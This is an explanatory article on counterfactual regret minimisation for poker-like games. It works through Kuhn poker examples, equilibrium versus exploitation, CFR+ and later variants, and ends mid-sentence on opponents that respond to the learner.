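# Counterfactual regret minimisation: does it adapt to opponents or only approximate Nash equilibrium?

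## Hidden-information games, equilibrium and regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a family of algorithms that compute strategies for games in which players hide information from one another. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* and used it to build poker programs. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with a variant of CFR. The algorithm usually learns through self-play, meaning that it plays against copies of itself.

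A good human player would notice that an opponent folds too often and start to bluff more. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus, which was trained in this way and beat elite professionals at six-player poker, played a fixed strategy and made no use of its opponents' observed tendencies. Such a program may still win extra money from a player who folds too often, or it may win nothing extra, depending on the kind of mistake. A game with three cards is enough to show why.

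### Game trees and information sets

In Kuhn poker, the deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip into the pot and receives one card; the third card stays face down. The first player may check, which adds nothing, or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and gives up the pot or calls by matching the chip. After a check, the second player may also check or may bet one chip. If the second player bets, the first player must fold or call. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

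A game tree shows everything that can happen in a game, starting with the deal, branching at every decision and ending in payoffs. Kuhn poker has six possible deals and five ways for the betting to go, so its tree has thirty endings. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Poker players, unlike chess players, do not know where they are in the game tree. In Kuhn poker, a first player with the queen cannot tell whether the opponent holds the jack or the king. Those two situations form one information set, and the player must act the same way in both. Each player has six information sets in this game. Zinkevich and colleagues limited their analysis to games of perfect recall, in which no player forgets an earlier action or observation.

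A strategy gives a probability for each action at each of a player's information sets. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, simplified matters by removing dominated choices, those which some alternative equals or beats in every situation, such as folding a king or calling with a jack. Five probabilities then describe the whole game:

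- the first player bets a jack with probability α, calls with a queen (after checking and facing a bet) with probability β, and bets a king with probability γ;
- the second player calls a bet with a queen with probability η, and bluffs with a jack after a check with probability ξ.

The reach probability of a situation is the chance that play arrives there. It is the product of the player's own contribution and everyone else's, with the deal of the cards counted among the others. Suppose the first player has checked a queen and now faces a bet from an opponent who bluffs with a third of jacks and bets every king. Each deal has probability 1/6 and the first player always checks a queen, so the reach probability is 1/6 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/18 when the opponent holds the jack and 1/6 × 1 × 1 = 1/6 when the opponent holds the king, which makes the king three times as likely. Calling therefore wins two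 chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, for an average loss of one chip, the same as folding. Calling would be better if the opponent bluffed slightly more often, and folding would be better if the opponent bluffed slightly less. The correct action at an information set thus depends on how the opponent plays cards that the player cannot see, which is why CFR keeps the two contributions separate.

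### The larger test games

Most experiments on adapting to opponents use larger games, such as Leduc hold'em, which Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) constructed in *Bayes' Bluff* as a small version of the casino game. The deck has six cards (two each of jack, queen and king), and each player antes one chip and receives one private card. After a betting round with two-chip raises, one public card is dealt, followed by a second round with four-chip raises. Each round allows at most two bets or raises. A player whose card pairs the public card wins. Otherwise the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. The game has 936 information sets, few enough for exact calculation on an ordinary computer.

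Heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em uses the full deck. Each player gets two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of every bet and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets. In the no-limit version, a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) lists roughly 10¹⁶¹ information sets for the no-limit variant used in competitions.

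### Best response and equilibrium

A strategy can be good by two different standards. One is to be a best response, which means earning the most against a given opponent strategy. A best response is comparatively easy to find because, as Schmid explains, fixing the opponent's probabilities turns the game into a problem for a single decision-maker. That problem can be solved by working up the tree from the endings and picking the best action at each information set. A best response never needs to randomise.

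A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Each strategy in it is a best response to the others. With $u_1$ for the first player's average payoff and σ for strategies, the first player's half of the condition reads

$$u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \ge u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) \quad \text{for every alternative } \sigma_1'.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives the first player the same average payoff, called the game value. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least their side of that value on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee doesn't extend to games with three or more players, where players who each choose an equilibrium independently may not form one with their combined strategies.

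Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is the amount beyond their own game value that an opponent can win by playing a best response to the strategy. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The game value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each gesture a third of the time. This averages 0 against any opponent, even one who plays only rock. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, because it beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors. But it loses 1 point a round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors.

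### What an equilibrium earns from mistakes

Brown and Sandholm point out that in games more complex than rock-paper-scissors, such as poker, an equilibrium strategy does win on average if the opponent chooses suboptimal actions. It doesn't need to detect the mistakes. For example, a player who calls with hopeless cards loses chips to a strategy that bets good ones. But an action is suboptimal in this sense only if it does worse against the equilibrium strategy itself, and many bad habits don't meet that condition.

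Kuhn poker makes the difference exact. Adding up the six deals gives the first player an average payoff per hand of

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\left[\alpha(1-3\eta) + \gamma\eta - \beta + \xi(3\beta - 1 - \gamma)\right].$$

The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies, which Hoehn and colleagues write as α = γ/3 and β = (1 + γ)/3, with γ anywhere between 0 and 1. The second player has only one, η = ξ = 1/3. If the first player uses any of these equilibrium strategies, η and ξ cancel out of the payoff formula, leaving −1/18. The first player therefore loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, however often the second player folds queens or bluffs with jacks.

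The table applies the formula and the same count of the six deals to two versions of the second player that fold too often but otherwise keep to equilibrium.

| Second player | First player's equilibrium, γ = 0 | First player's equilibrium, γ = 1 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the equilibrium | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Folds every queen to a bet | −1/18 | −1/18 | 1/9 |
| Folds every card to a bet | −1/18 | 1/9 | 19/18 |

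If the second player folds every queen, the first player can turn an expected loss into an expected gain by betting every jack and checking every king, but no equilibrium strategy gains anything from this mistake. If the second player also blunders by folding kings, one equilibrium strategy profits because it bluffs with a third of its jacks, while another never bets and so gains nothing. Even the one that profits earns only about a tenth of what the best response does. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) makes the same point about ordinary poker. Against someone who always folds, always raising does far better than any equilibrium strategy, because an equilibrium strategy sometimes folds bad hands before the opponent can fold.

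The extra money comes with a risk. Suppose the first player answers the queen-folder by betting every jack, checking every king and calling with a third of queens. This earns 1/9 a hand, a gain of 1/6 over equilibrium. If the second player then starts calling with every queen, the first player loses 7/18 a hand. The counter-strategy has an exploitability of 1/3, twice its gain over equilibrium.

In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) tested something close to the opening question in Leduc hold'em. They computed an equilibrium with CFR and then distorted it to build opponents, including a "nit", poker slang for a player who folds too much. A best response could win 0.48 big blinds a hand from the stronger version of the nit. The CFR equilibrium won −0.002, effectively nothing, over three runs of 3,000 hands, and a neural network they had trained to adjust to its opponents won 0.082.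 Theory predicts the equilibrium's result, because Caen and colleagues changed the nit's play only at information sets where the equilibrium already mixed several actions, and all the actions an equilibrium mixes do equally well against the other side's equilibrium strategy. Their nit is equivalent to the queen-folder, but in a larger game. A player who also folded hands that no equilibrium would fold would have lost some money to the CFR equilibrium.

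### Units and the size of an edge

Poker researchers report results in thousandths of a bet per hand. In limit hold'em the usual unit is the millibet, a thousandth of the small bet, the fixed bet in the first two rounds. Other papers use thousandths of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In the limit game that Southey and colleagues describe, the forced bets are 5 and 10 units and the small bet is 10, so the two units are equal. Leduc hold'em has no blinds, so *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) counts the ante as a big blind.

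Zinkevich and colleagues report that a player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand, the average of 500 in one seat and 1,000 in the other. They also report that a player who is better by 10 millibets a hand needs over a million hands to be 95 per cent certain of finishing ahead. Over any match that a person could play, luck can therefore hide a difference in skill that matters to researchers.

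Their matches against real programs indicate how much a near-equilibrium strategy fails to win. Their best CFR strategy won 55 millibets a hand from PsOpti4, part of the program that won the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition, while strategies they computed specifically to beat PsOpti4 won 175. Against S2298, an equilibrium program with fewer weaknesses, the figures were 36 and 52.5. The CFR strategy had no information about either opponent, and it won roughly a third as much as the tailored strategies against PsOpti4 and two thirds as much against S2298. The PsOpti4 comparison is rough because those matches were accurate only to about 20 millibets.

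### Regret

Regret describes a learner who plays the same game repeatedly and may change strategy each time, whereas equilibrium and best response describe finished strategies. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) starts with a single round of rock-paper-scissors. A player shows rock against paper and loses 1. Paper would have tied, so the regret for paper is 1, and scissors would have won 1, so the regret for scissors is 2.

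Over many rounds the comparison is with the best single strategy in hindsight. After T rounds, player i's average regret is

$$R_i^T = \max_{s}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[g_t(s) - g_t(\sigma_i^t)\big],$$

where $g_t(s)$ is what strategy s would earn the player on average against the opponent's strategy in round t, and $\sigma_i^t$ is the strategy that the player actually used in that round. Someone who plays the equilibrium for 100 rounds against the rock-heavy opponent above expects to earn nothing, while always playing paper would have earned 25 on average. The average regret is about 0.25 a round, the very sum that the equilibrium left on the table.

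An algorithm minimises regret if this average goes to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. This is a limited guarantee, because regret is measured against the best single strategy held throughout. If an opponent plays rock for 50 rounds and then scissors for 50, the best single choice is rock, which earns 50 points. Switching from paper to rock after round 50 would have earned 100, but a learner with zero regret could have earned only 50.

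The formula also doesn't specify where the opponent's strategies come from. Zinkevich and colleagues require average regret to approach zero whatever the opponent plays, so the opponent may be a copy of the learner, a fixed player or a person who is also learning. The implications of low regret depend on which it is. When two learners in a zero-sum game both have low average regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Against the fixed, rock-heavy player, a learner can achieve low regret only by playing paper nearly all the time.

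## How counterfactual regret minimisation updates a strategy

CFR keeps a separate regret for each action at each information set, so its memory grows only in proportion to the number of information sets. Keeping a running regret for every complete strategy would be impractical because there are too many strategies. In Kuhn poker, a player has six information sets with two actions each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 strategies that never randomise. Leduc hold'em has only 288 information sets once equivalent suits are merged, yet *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts its number of such strategies above 10⁸⁶.

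### One iteration

An iteration starts with a current strategy for each player. On the first iteration every action has the same probability. The algorithm then works out what each action at each information set would have earned. For player i, information set I and action a, the counterfactual value on iteration t is

$$v_i^t(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^t(h)\, u_i^t(h,a).$$

The sum runs over the situations h in the information set. The weight $\pi_{-i}^t(h)$ is the part of the reach probability that comes from the opponent and the cards, and $u_i^t(h,a)$ is the player's average payoff from taking action a in situation h if everyone then follows the current strategies.

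The value of the current strategy at I is the average of these action values, using the current probabilities $\sigma_i^t(I,a)$. Subtracting it gives the action's counterfactual regret for the iteration, which the algorithm adds to a running total:

$$r_i^t(I,a) = v_i^t(I,a) - \sum_{b}\sigma_i^t(I,b)\,v_i^t(I,b), \qquad R_i^t(I,a) = R_i^{t-1}(I,a) + r_i^t(I,a).$$

Regret matching turns the totals into the next strategy. With $[x]^+$ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

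$$\sigma_i^{t+1}(I,a) = \frac{[R_i^t(I,a)]^+}{\sum_b [R_i^t(I,b)]^+}.$$

In Neller and Lanctot's rock-paper-scissors example, a player with a regret of 1 for paper and 2 for scissors would next play paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. If no action has a positive total regret, the player chooses uniformly at random.

Finally, the algorithm updates the average strategy, which after T iterations is

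$$\bar\sigma_i^T(I,a) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_i^t(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I,a)}{\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_i^t(I)},$$

where $\pi_i^t(I)$ is the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching I. In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
set regret[I][a] = 0 and total[I][a] = 0 everywhere

repeat T times:
    for every information set I:
        strategy[I] = positive parts of regret[I], scaled to sum to 1
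                      (equal probabilities if none is positive)
    for each player i and each information set I of player i:
        for each action a:
            value[a] = sum over situations h in I of
                       (opponent's and cards' reach of h)
                       x (average payoff to i after a at h)
        current = sum over a of strategy[I][a] x value[a]
        for each action a:
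            regret[I][a] += value[a] - current
            total[I][a]  += (i's own reach of I) x strategy[I][a]

return total[I], scaled to sum to 1, for every I
```

A program can do this in one pass through the game tree, carrying reach probabilities down from the deal and payoffs back up from the endings.

### A queen facing a bet

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet on the first iteration, when both players still play at random. The first player has either the jack or the king. Each of those deals has probability 1/6 and the first player bets half the time, so each opposing card has weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for a counterfactual value of 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. Folding loses the ante either way, for a value of −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. The current strategy calls and folds equally often, so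 its value is −1/12.

Calling therefore has a regret of 0 − (−1/12) = 1/12, and folding has −1/6 + 1/12 = −1/12. Only calling has a positive total regret, so on the second iteration the second player always calls with a queen.

Calling every time with a queen is a sensible reply to an opponent who bets jacks as often as kings, although in equilibrium the second player would call with only a third of queens. The same arithmetic at the other information sets leads the first player to bet every card on the second iteration. Each opposing card now has weight 1/6, so calling is worth 0 and folding is worth −1/3, and calling is still the better action. The second player's running totals become 1/12 for calling and −1/12 − 1/3 = −5/12 for folding.

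Meanwhile, the second player has been calling with every queen and king, so the first player's bets with jacks have been losing. On the third iteration the first player bets only 3/8 of jacks, along with 3/4 of kings. Once the first player bets jacks less than a third as often as kings, folding queens becomes better than calling, and the second player's regrets start to shift towards folding. Each learner keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy, and the strategies in use can swing widely. The average strategy is the one that converges to equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot describe the belief that the final strategy does so as the most common misunderstanding of CFR.

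### Why the weight leaves out the player's own choices

The first player's queen shows why a counterfactual value ignores the player's own probability of reaching a decision. On the second iteration the first player bets every queen, so never has to answer a bet after checking one. If the weight included the player's own reach probability, it would be zero, and the regrets at that decision would not change. The player would not learn how to answer a bet after checking, so could not judge whether checking was a good idea. CFR instead calculates the weight as if the player had tried to reach the decision. The second player on this iteration bets every card after a check, so both opposing cards have weight 1/6, and the first player learns that folding the queen would be 1/3 of a chip worse than calling.

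Leaving out the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching a situation does not distort the comparison between actions. With perfect recall, the player has made the same choices with the same information on the way to every situation in an information set, so this contribution is the same for all of them. The opponent's contribution has to stay in because it can vary with the hidden card.

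*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the benefit as non-zero updates even at information sets that play rarely reaches. This holds when the player's own choices make the information set rare. If the opponent's choices never lead there, the weight is zero and the regrets don't change. CFR therefore learns most about the situations its current opponent brings about, and in self-play that opponent is another copy of the algorithm.

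The average strategy weights each iteration's strategy by the player's own reach probability, because it should behave like a player who picks one of the past strategies at random before each hand and sticks to it. Over the first three iterations, the first player checks a queen with probability 1/2, 0 and 1/4, and calls a bet after that check with probability 1/2, 1 and 1. The weighted average probability of calling is (1/4 + 0 + 1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. A simple average would give 5/6, because it would give equal weight to the second iteration, in which the player never checked a queen.

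### The 2007 theorems and experiment

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that these separate calculations control regret for the whole game. Their first result is that a player's average overall regret is at most the sum, over the player's information sets, of the largest positive average regret at each:

$$R_i^T \le \sum_{I} \max_a \frac{[R_i^T(I,a)]^+}{T}.$$

Driving every local regret towards zero is therefore enough. Their second result is that regret matching does so at a known rate. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ the number of the player's information sets and $|A_i|$ the largest number of actions at any of them, then

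$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many iterations. Both results hold for any sequence of opponent strategies, in self-play or outside it.

The guarantee is very loose in practice. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues ran CFR on a lopsided version of matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and payoffs range from −2 to 4. Each player has one information set with two actions, so the bound after T iterations is 6√2/√T, which takes 72 million iterations to fall to 0.001. CFR first reached an exploitability of 0.001 on iteration 3,539.

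Zinkevich and colleagues tried the algorithm on heads-up limit hold'em. The full game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, which was far too many, so they built an abstraction. In each round, they ranked hands by strength, with a bonus for those whose final strength was still uncertain, and split them into ten equal groups. They merged hands that had passed through the same groups. The abstraction had 1.65 trillion states and 57 million information sets, or one information set for every 5.6 million in the full game. It was still a hundred times larger than any abstraction solved before.

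Each iteration sampled a single deal. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the average strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 millibets a hand. Its exploitability had fallen below 13 within the first two days. A smaller abstraction with five groups per round needed 100 million iterations and 33 hours on one processor to reach 3.4. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of information sets. Larger abstractions also produced stronger strategies. In the full game, the ten-group strategy beat the five-group one by 20 millibets a hand.

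The figure of 2.2 applies only inside the abstraction, where the opponent must also treat merged hands as identical, which a real opponent need not do. Researchers had no practical way to calculate exploitability in the full game until 2011. Bowling and colleagues report that Hyperborean 2007, a competition program the same university had built with a variant of CFR, was then found to be exploitable for 298 millibets a hand. The small game that CFR had solved almost perfectly was a poor approximation of the full game.

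### CFR+

One way to close that gap was to solve the full game, which called for a faster algorithm. Oskari Tammelin proposed CFR+ in 2014. Its most important change is to the running totals, which can no longer go below zero:

$$R_i^t(I,a) = \max\!\left(R_i^{t-1}(I,a) + r_i^t(I,a),\; 0\right).$$

Ordinary regret matching also gives no probability to an action with negative total regret, but it keeps the negative number. In the Kuhn example, the total regret for folding a queen was −5/12 after two iterations. Suppose the first player then stopped bluffing with jacks and bet every king. Folding would beat calling by 1/6 on each iteration, so the second player would need three iterations to bring the total for folding above zero. Under CFR+, that total would have been zero instead of −5/12, and the second player would fold two thirds of queens after one iteration.

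Tammelin and colleagues made this intuition precise by comparing the learner with strategies that may switch action during play, rather than with the best single action. Compared with a strategy that switches up to k − 1 times, the new rule's total regret is at most k times its ordinary bound, so its average regret still goes to zero. Ordinary regret matching may do badly even compared with a strategy that switches once. This matters in self-play because the best action at a decision keeps changing as the other copy learns.

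CFR+ makes three other changes. It weights iteration t by t in the average strategy, so that early, near-random play has little effect. This weighting helped CFR+ but made ordinary CFR worse. CFR+ also sweeps the whole tree instead of sampling it, and updates the players in turn rather than simultaneously.

On ten random games with 1,000 actions per player, CFR took an average of 510 iterations to reduce exploitability to 0.001, while CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, but CFR had not reached it after 10,000. Theory does not predict this speedup, since the proved bound for CFR+ falls at the same rate as the bound for CFR and is twice as large with the new weighting.

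### Cepheus

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues reported using CFR+ to "essentially" solve heads-up limit hold'em, the smallest variant of poker that people play competitively. They used no abstraction, but they merged hands that differ only in the names of the suits. This lost no information and reduced the game to 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about a thousand times more than anyone had solved before.

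Storing the regrets and the average strategy in the usual way would have taken 262 terabytes. The team reduced this to under 11 terabytes by rounding the values to whole numbers, sorting them so that similar hands were adjacent, compressing them and keeping them on disk. They also divided the game after the second betting round into 110,565 parts and spread these over a cluster with 4,800 processor cores. The computation ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, which would be 900 years of work for a single core.

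The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 millibets a hand. The team had aimed for 1 because a lifetime of play would not reliably reveal a difference that small from a perfect strategy. Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years comes to about 61 million hands. The luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so even a perfect opponent expected to win 1 millibet a hand would have about a one in twenty chance of being behind after that many hands. The solution also bounds the dealer's advantage between 87.7 and 89.7 millibets a hand.

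Cepheus plays the current strategy of CFR+, which turned out to be less exploitable than the average strategy in this case. The current strategy of CFR+ often converges in practice without averaging, although the proof covers only the average.

Bowling and colleagues then matched Cepheus against earlier programs of known exploitability.

| Program | A best response would win (millibets a hand) | Cepheus won |
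|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Cepheus won between 4 and 25 per cent of the most that could be won from each opponent. Hyperborean 2009, the most exploitable program in the table, lost less to Cepheus than its 2007 predecessor did. Its designers had solved a finer abstraction in separate pieces, which improved its ordinary play but left larger weaknesses that a specialised opponent could exploit.

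Cepheus did much better against people, although it did not adjust to any of them. Visitors to its website played more than 3.5 million hands and lost an average of 170 millibets a hand. To separate skill from luck, the team ranked regular players on half of their hands and measured them on the other half. The weakest fifth lost 225 millibets a hand and the strongest fifth lost 87, still more than the 50 that a professional commonly hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

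### Discounting and prediction

Researchers have kept changing the update rule since CFR+. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main versions side by side. In the table below, R is an action's running total, r is its regret on the latest iteration and d is a discount factor. The last column gives the weight of iteration t in the average strategy, on top of the player's own reach probability.

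| Rule | New running total | Regret matching uses | Weight in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | $R^{t-1} + r^t$ | $[R^t]^+$ | 1 |
| CFR+ | $[R^{t-1} + r^t]^+$ | $R^t$ | t |
| Discounted CFR | $d\,R^{t-1} + r^t$ | $[R^t]^+$ | t² |
| Predictive CFR+ | $[R^{t-1} + r^t]^+$ | $[R^t + r^t]^+$ | a chosen power of t |

Discounted CFR, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, gradually forgets old regrets. The first iterations pit random strategies against each other, and the regrets they produce can mislead the learner for a long time. The discount factor is

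$$d = \frac{(t-1)^{\alpha}}{(t-1)^{\alpha}+1}$$

for a positive total, with a separate exponent β in place of α for a negative one. The recommended values are α = 1.5 and β = 0. A negative total then halves on every iteration, while a positive regret from the first iteration eventually shrinks to about 11 per cent of its original size and one from the hundredth to about 82 per cent. CFR+ is the extreme case in which positive totals never shrink and negative ones vanish at once. According to Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, the recommended settings consistently beat CFR+ in practice.

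Predictive CFR+ predicts the next regret before choosing the next strategy, usually by assuming it will equal the last one. The algorithm adds this prediction to the total, applies regret matching and then discards the prediction, so the stored total contains only regrets that actually occurred. This works well when the opponent's strategy changes slowly between iterations, as it tends to in self-play once learning has settled. The prediction is about the other learner's next step in the computation, not how a future opponent will play.

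Kim and Sandholm regard predictive CFR+ as the strongest version for most applications, but poker is a partial exception. According to Xu and colleagues, a version that combines prediction with discounting converges faster in games other than poker. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) compares predictive methods without alternation to alternation without prediction. After 10,000 iterations of Kuhn poker, the standard predictive method had 14 times lower exploitability than alternation. In Leduc hold'em, however, alternation beat every predictive method without alternation by a factor of 19 to 70.

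Theorists have also found rules with better guarantees. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) reviews work showing that the rules behind CFR+ and its predictive version can be unstable, because small changes in the totals may cause large jumps in strategy. Stabilised versions have a guaranteed error bound that falls as 1/T rather than 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, so making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many iterations instead of a hundred times as many. Some stabilised versions need parameter tuning, but newer ones don't.

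### Alternating updates

Among other changes, CFR+ updates the players' strategies in turn. In the original algorithm, each player responds to the other's previous strategy. In CFR+, the first player updates, and the second player then responds to the first player's new strategy.

Li and Huang found that, with the same number of iterations and the same regret rule, alternating updates gave 119 times lower exploitability in Kuhn poker and 321 times lower in Leduc hold'em. Across 47 small games without a tree structure, the median was 41 times lower. The advantage was smaller in three versions of liar's dice, a bluffing game, where it fell from 8 times to 3 times as the game grew.

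Li and Huang found evidence against the common explanation that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect prediction. They gave the second player the same fresh information in two ways. Alternation adds the resulting regret to the running total, while their comparison algorithm used it only as a temporary forecast when choosing the next strategy, as in predictive CFR+. If the explanation were right, the two should have performed about equally, but the forecasting version had 33 times higher exploitability in the median small game, 75 times higher in Kuhn poker and about 1,500 times higher in Leduc hold'em.

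In a family of two-action games, the forecasting player did badly because its stored totals stayed close to zero. Each new forecast therefore dominated the decision, and the player kept jumping between always choosing one action and always choosing the other. Under alternation, the totals grew and each new regret changed the strategy less. Permanently storing half of the fresh signal was enough to bring the median small game within a factor of three of full alternation. Performance was more sensitive to the signal's freshness, as replacing just 1 per cent of it with the previous iteration's signal raised the median exploitability by a factor of 2.6.

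An exact formula explains part of alternation's benefit. Neil Burch and colleagues showed in 2019 that alternation subtracts an extra term from the usual sum of the two players' regrets. This term measures how much better the first player's new strategies do than the old ones against the opponent's current strategies, and it is never negative under the CFR+ rule. In Li and Huang's small games, lower regret accounted for about 60 per cent of the median improvement on a logarithmic scale, and the extra term accounted for most of the rest. Nobody has yet proved why the regrets are so much lower, or that alternation generally improves the rate of convergence.

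With alternating updates, each player responds to the opponent's current strategy. The opponent then changes its strategy in response, and the process favours strategies that still perform well as the opponent adapts.

### Larger games and faster hardware

All of these rules use a table with an entry for every action at every information set. For games too large for a table, researchers train neural networks to estimate the entries. Xu and colleagues found that counterfactual regrets are hard for a network to learn because they are weighted by the opponent's reach probability. That probability becomes tiny after a long sequence of actions, so the regrets vary over many orders of magnitude. Xu and colleagues instead trained networks on the same payoff differences without the weighting, which let them build neural versions of the discounted and predictive rules. These converged faster in standard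 test games than other neural methods that learn only from sampled play.

Where a table does fit, graphics processors can now fill it much faster. Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations that handle each level of the tree in one step. They compared their program with the widely used OpenSpiel library running on an ordinary processor. In Kuhn poker, which has 58 nodes, overhead made their program 360 times slower, and in Leduc hold'em it was about half as fast. On a version of battleship with 52 million nodes, it was about 4,100 times faster. They acknowledge that some of this speedup comes from comparing different kinds of hardware. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold gain from compiling a game into a fixed sequence of operations that the graphics processor can replay.

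*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) applies similar ideas to no-limit hold'em, with calculations fast enough to run during a hand. On a single desktop machine, an iteration takes about 50 milliseconds after the first public cards are dealt. Given the same running time, the program's exploitability is about one-seventh that of an efficient existing solver.

Kim and Sandholm's program goes through the same sequence of strategies as ordinary CFR, but faster. A calculation that once took a day may now take less than a minute, though in self-play it still arrives at the same average strategy. The program needs at least as much memory as ordinary CFR, so it does not extend the method to larger games.

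## Why self-play leads to equilibrium and a fixed opponent does not

The 2007 theorems bound one player's regret however the opponent plays. Getting from low regret to a Nash equilibrium requires another result, which Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, calls "a well-known theorem of unknown origin". Its short proof shows where the opponent's behaviour matters.

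### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players have played T rounds of a zero-sum game and each has an average regret of at most ε. Let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be their average strategies and $\bar u$ the first player's average payoff over the T rounds. Against any one opponent strategy, an average strategy earns the average of what its component strategies would earn. The definition of regret then gives one inequality for each player:

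$$\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \bar\sigma_2) \le \bar u + \varepsilon, \qquad \min_{\sigma_2'} u_1(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2') \ge \bar u - \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the first player's regret is small, so no single strategy would have earned that player much more than $\bar u$. The second follows from the second player's regret, with the sign reversed because one player's gain is the other's loss.

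The first player's average strategy earns at least $\bar u - \varepsilon$ against every opponent strategy, including $\bar\sigma_2$, and no strategy earns more than $\bar u + \varepsilon$ against $\bar\sigma_2$. The first player can therefore gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. The same is true of the second player, so the two average strategies form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

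The second inequality holds only if the second player also has low regret. Otherwise, the first player's low regret means only that it did nearly as well as any single strategy could have done against the strategies the second player actually used. This does not show how well the first player would do against other opponents.

### A player who never bluffs

If the opponent never changes strategy, $\bar\sigma_2$ is that strategy, and $\bar u$ is what $\bar\sigma_1$ earns against it. The first inequality then implies that $\bar\sigma_1$ is an ε-best response to $\bar\sigma_2$.

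In Kuhn poker, the same update leads to a different strategy when the opponent is fixed. Suppose CFR plays second against a fixed first player who bets every king and no other card. After checking, this player folds a jack to a bet and calls with a queen two thirds of the time, as in one of the equilibria. If CFR holds a queen and faces a bet, the opponent must have the king. That deal has probability 1/6, so calling, which loses two chips, has a counterfactual value of −1/3, and folding, which loses one, has a value of −1/6.

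On the first iteration the learner calls half the time, which is worth −1/4. Folding therefore has a regret of 1/12 and calling has −1/12. From the second iteration on, the learner always folds, and its average probability of calling after T iterations is 1/(2T). The equilibrium strategy calls a third of the time. In self-play, a second player who always folded queens would give the first player a reason to start bluffing, and the bluffs would make calling worthwhile again, but the fixed player never starts bluffing.

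The learner earns 1/9 of a chip a hand from this opponent, twice the 1/18 that the equilibrium strategy earns. But it never faces a bet while holding a king, because the king is the only card this opponent bets. The weights at that information set are therefore always zero, the regrets never change, and the learner's strategy still folds the best card in the deck half the time. With a jack or a queen after a check, betting and checking earn the same against this opponent, so the learner keeps choosing at random there too. A worst-case opponent could win 2/3 of a chip a hand from the finished strategy. The strategy's exploitability is 13/18, thirteen times what the learner gained by adapting. One way to reduce this risk is to train a restricted response, which leaves the opponent free to play anything part of the time during training.

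### Opponents that respond

Between a player who never changes and one who learns freely, there are many other possible occupants of the second seat. Davis studied opponents who see the learner's current strategy and answer it with the most damaging strategy on a fixed menu. Write f(σ) for the answer to σ. If CFR plays against this opponent and has an average regret of at most ε, then

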